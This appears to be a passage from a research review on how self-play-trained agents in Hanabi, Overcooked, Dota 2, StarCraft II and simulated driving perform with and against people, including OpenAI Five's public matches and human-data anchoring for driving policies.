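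Three players reached 24 out of 25 with the other-play agent, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored a total of 70 over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do when a partner's moves make no sense to them.

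Other-play also assumes that the strangers an agent meets have themselves trained to play with strangers, but human Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards. An agent's score with separately trained copies of itself was evidently a poor predictor of its score with people. In results that Siu and colleagues collected from earlier work, other-play agents averaged 22.5 with separately trained copies and 15.8 with people. A self-play agent that had also learned to predict its own cards averaged 21.1 with separately trained copies and 9.2 with people.

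Human partners' play explains part of the drop from about 24 in self-play. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), pairs of people on the website Hanab.live average 17, and the best rule-based agents had averaged 15 with people. An average of 15.8 is therefore close to what another person would achieve, though the players and conditions in these studies differed.

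The dislike might come from reinforcement learning in general or from the way this agent had learned. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested this with 241 people and eight agents in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the researchers discarded the first game with each. People gave some of the highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning. At the first level of this method, an agent learns to act on what the cards and hints literally establish, with no private codes. At each further level, the agent assumes that its partner plays like an agent from the level below. People can therefore like a learned agent at least as well as a hand-written one, if the training keeps its moves understandable.

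An agent's score with a human partner was only weakly related to how that person rated its teamwork (r = .35). Much of this relationship came from an agent that moved at random, which everyone disliked. Without that agent, the correlation fell to .20, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with other kinds of AI agent did not predict these ratings (r = .05). Other-play had the highest average score with other kinds of agent but was among the agents people rated lowest.

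Obvious blunders may matter more. Players could press a button when a move looked questionable. Of the presses made after an agent played a card, 43% followed a card that was clearly unplayable given the information the agent had. Agents made such moves in less than about 1% of cases when they played with each other, so the moves would barely affect an average score. The exact correlations between ratings and the agents' habits deserve less weight because they are based on only eight agents.

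A trial with 94 students produced a similar pattern. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), each student played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent that had learned by playing with that rule-based agent. On a scale from 1 to 6, students rated the person's cooperativeness at 4.1, the rule-based agent's at 3.7 and the learned agent's at 2.4. They found out whether each partner was human before giving their ratings, which may have raised the person's rating but can't explain the gap between the two agents. The learned agent had trained with only one partner, so the result is better evidence about narrow training than about reinforcement learning in general.

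### Human proxies as a benchmark

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually choose between agents by testing them with human proxies. In Overcooked, the agents that performed best with proxies have mostly also performed best with people. This was true of the human-aware agent of 2019, fictitious co-play and the 2026 method. However, the human-aware agent's advantage was larger with the 2019 proxy than with people, and that proxy can't reproduce how people adapt to a rigid agent.

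A benchmark of this kind also relies on very little human play. Zhang and colleagues trained their proxies on recordings Carroll and colleagues had published seven years earlier. They reserved five games from each of four kitchens and three from Forced Coordination for the proxies used in testing, so the benchmark represents all human players with 23 recorded games. A proxy trained on five games blends the habits of at most ten people, and it may never show one player's stubbornness or another's confusion.

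If researchers repeatedly choose the methods that do best with proxies from the same few recordings, they may gradually select for agents that suit those proxies. Knott and colleagues also found that average reward with proxies can miss improvements that hand-written tests detect. Neither kind of test measures whether people would want to play with the agent again.

### What short paid games leave out

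All the Overcooked trials measure first encounters. Zhang and colleagues' participants played one game with each agent, and Strouse and colleagues' played about four one-minute games with each. This can test whether an agent cooperates with a stranger, but a household robot would work with the same few people for months. They might learn its habits well enough that its rigidity no longer mattered, or they might grow tired of stepping aside for it. Even in the 2021 Hanabi trial, scores rose significantly between the first three games and the last three, which Siu and colleagues attributed to people adapting.

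Failure in these games also has minor consequences. A collision in a simulated corridor wastes a moment and perhaps reduces a player's bonus by a few cents. People who tolerate that might not tolerate a robot that blocks a real doorway, and players in a paid study can't replace an agent they dislike. The results may not carry over to other groups of people either. Most participants were online workers or students, and the Hanabi experts judged the same agent far more harshly than the novices did.

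A small trial can't rule out rare failures. If 73 people each play one game with an agent and no serious failure occurs, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. The two most recent Overcooked trials also covered only two small kitchens, where both players could see everything.

These trials show that narrow cooperative training produces poor partners and that wider training produces better ones. None of them had people play against agents in a competitive version of the same game, so they don't show whether a competitive agent with equally narrow training would have coped better with people. Carroll and colleagues removed the games of people who seemed to be trying to break the agents, which is reasonable in a study of cooperation, but a study of competition would have counted those people's wins.

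## Records from public play and from driving among people

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone with an internet connection play the video game Dota 2 with or against OpenAI Five, a program trained by self-play. It invited players to look for weaknesses in the program.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one "hero" and cooperates with four teammates to win by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how five copies of one network controlled a team's five heroes. In training, the team played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Days before the public event, it beat the reigning world champions 2–0.

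### The public matches of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Its 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, mostly when they were losing or disliked the choice of heroes. It won 4,075 of the other 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

People needed 459 games to get their first win, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games. One team won ten of those games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 teams won the remaining 32, so at least 24 of them won only once. The teams that won at least once lost about three quarters of their games.

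The team with ten wins got them in a row using a consistent strategy, which ONE Esports describes in *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. Its players avoided group fights and attacked buildings elsewhere on the map. They killed the enemy's computer-controlled soldiers before the soldiers reached the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy soldiers are nearby. They also used invisibility to escape and bought items for destroying buildings quickly. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient.

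This strategy denied OpenAI Five the large group battles it relied on. Early in training, it had fallen far behind whenever its opponents avoided fights, and later versions learned to gather resources when behind. But its opponents in training were copies of itself that also tended to fight, so it may have had little practice against a team that kept avoiding fights.

WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that the winning team could repeat its strategy because OpenAI had switched off learning during the event. The public therefore played against a fixed policy, as did the adversaries trained against KataGo. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out, although players had worked together to catalogue weaknesses. Most of the players who won were highly ranked and few teams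 won twice, which supports his claim. Brockman also blamed some weaknesses on hand-written parts of the program, such as the rules for the order of purchases, which more training would not improve.

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games against the public but was far from unbeatable, so that win rate is a poor measure of its worst-case performance. After the event, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of their code. Rerun used about 20% as much computation as OpenAI Five and won over 98% of games against it. It had not trained specifically to exploit OpenAI Five and was probably just the better player.

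OpenAI also restricted players to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded the items that let one player control several units. The games therefore didn't test strategies that depended on the other heroes or on those items.

### AlphaStar's ranked games

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested DeepMind's AlphaStar program in ranked games on StarCraft II's official server. Each player commands one of three races with different units, and the team entered one agent per race under anonymous accounts. The server chose the opponents and maps. The final agents won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg, and were rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

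These win rates look low compared with OpenAI Five's because the server matches players of similar strength. People also had less chance to find weaknesses, since they didn't know they were playing AlphaStar and couldn't practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues state that the test does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player quoted in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), said he could still spot some weaknesses.

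Besides self-play, AlphaStar's main agents trained in a league with "exploiters", agents whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained only by self-play had a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that also trained against older versions of itself. But the self-play agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

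AlphaStar also relied on human games. Its agents began by imitating people and were penalized in later training for departing from the imitation policy. In the smaller experiment, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Vinyals and colleagues used human data partly to help with exploration and partly to make the agents robust against strategies people were likely to use. AlphaStar's record is therefore poor evidence that competitive self-play without human data prepares an agent to play against people.

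### People on OpenAI Five's side

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program only with copies of itself as teammates. The company had assumed that playing with people would need dedicated training, and OpenAI (2019) reports that it was surprised by how well mixed teams worked without it. Testers said that they felt supported by the bots and learned from them. One recalled that a bot had sacrificed its hero for hers.

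GamesBeat counts 42,729 public games in all, which leaves about 35,000 cooperative ones. These accounts don't compare the mixed teams' performance with that of any other kind of team, so the number of games shows that people wanted to play but provides little evidence about coordination.

Carroll and colleagues argued that mixed teams of people and agents may have succeeded in Dota and Capture the Flag because of the agents' individual ability. If three superhuman agents could beat most teams while their two human teammates contributed nothing, a win would not be evidence of cooperation. In OpenAI's exhibition match, both sides had two people and three bots, so the bots' individual skill gave neither side an advantage. But one mixed team was bound to win, however badly both coordinated.

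A better test would compare how the same people play with different teammates of equal individual skill. Cross-play would also help. OpenAI Five and Rerun were trained separately, so a team with three heroes controlled by one and two by the other would have shown whether each relied on private conventions. Berner and colleagues only report games in which the two were opponents.

In the public event, thousands of people played against the program and thousands played with it, in the same game. This was close to a direct comparison of competition and cooperation, but OpenAI measured wins in the competitive mode and described impressions in the cooperative one. People also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill and in what they wanted from the game.

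### Who goes first at a junction

Drivers who meet at a junction need a convention for who goes first. Self-play rewards a policy for following the same convention as its copies, even if people follow a different one.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, without recordings of human driving. The cars received rewards for reaching points on their route and penalties for collisions, among other things, but no penalty for ignoring give-way lines on side roads.

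The researchers then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the car that went first changed in only one encounter. The copies had learned to coordinate in this test without learning the right-of-way rule that human drivers would expect them to follow.

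The policy might brake if the other car kept going, so it wouldn't necessarily hit a human driver in 59% of such encounters. In CARLA, a driving simulator with scripted traffic, Sisask and colleagues watched 117 cases in which their car broke the stop-sign rule. In 62% it didn't need to give way, and in 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place. In the other 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation. Sometimes it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both braked, and then neither did anything to resolve the standoff, much like the two cooks in Cramped Room.

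One driver's caution can't fully make up for another's recklessness. Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random collision penalty between 0 and 1, so some had much less incentive to avoid crashing. Cars with a penalty below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include one. The other car's penalty made little difference.

### Large-scale self-play and simulated traffic

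The best-known result of this kind comes from Gigaflow, a self-play driving system published in 2025. According to Sisask and colleagues, its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting collisions and driving off the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. But Gigaflow's figure comes from self-play, where it drove among copies of itself.

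Tests with other kinds of drivers are more informative. In Waymax, a simulator built around recorded traffic, one car follows the tested policy and the rest follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps each car a safe distance behind the one in front. Gigaflow collided in 0.43% of these scenes, and the two policies from Sisask and colleagues collided in 2.20% and 4.32%. A replay of the original human driver's path collided in 0.61%, but it couldn't react to the simulated cars, so Gigaflow's lower rate doesn't show that it drives more safely than a person. These scenes are also a limited test of whether a policy can negotiate with people, because the formula mostly governs following distance.

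Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that Gigaflow's developers used nine separately tuned reward terms and varied the simulated world to produce natural driving. With a simpler reward for arriving safely, a policy might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Designers can add a term for each such habit, but only if they anticipate it.

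### Half an hour of human driving

The alternative is to keep the driving policy close to human behavior during self-play, as Diplodocus did in Diplomacy. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) tried this with 200 traffic scenes, and *SPACeR* (2025) used a large model of human driving to reward human-like behavior. Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human data would be enough.

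They first train a network to imitate a small sample of recorded driving, then freeze it as an "anchor" $\tau$. A new policy $\pi$ learns by self-play from random weights, with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o))\big]$$

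The first term is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises departures from the anchor in the situations $o$ that the policy encounters. Suppose the anchor waits at a junction 90% of the time and goes 10% of the time. The divergence is about 0.04 for a policy that waits 80% of the time and about 1.76 for one that waits 10% of the time. The penalty therefore pushes the policy towards the human choice when either order of crossing would earn the same reward.

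Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes, each nine seconds long, in which every other road user followed a recorded human path. A collision counts as "at fault" if the tested car caused it.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
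| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. A model that learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of driving, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. With 30 minutes of data, though, the share of cars that arrived safely hardly changed, because more cars left the road and more had collisions that counted as the other driver's fault. Some of those collisions may be artefacts, because the anchored policy drives more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds per scene on average instead of 3.8, and a recorded car behind it can't brake.

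The anchored policy's crashes were also less severe. Of its at-fault collisions, 2.0% involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for the policy without human data. In the videos, the anchored policy kept farther from other cars and gave way at junctions, while the policy without human data drove through narrow gaps.

Driving among recorded cars is a narrow test of a policy. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against the recordings had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with recorded traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the at-fault rate of the anchored policies rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although in some of those scenes a recorded car cut in so abruptly that avoiding it was almost impossible.

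Local driving habits are a further difficulty. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city by self-play on that city's map, with no recordings of local drivers. The map includes the lane layout but no information about how readily those drivers let other cars in.

Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well their results would apply on real roads. A real driver might brake for a pushy car and prevent a crash that the simulator would count, or might learn that a cautious car always gives way and start cutting in front of it. Recorded drivers cannot react in either way, whereas the Dota players could try a trick, see how the program responded and use it again in the next game.
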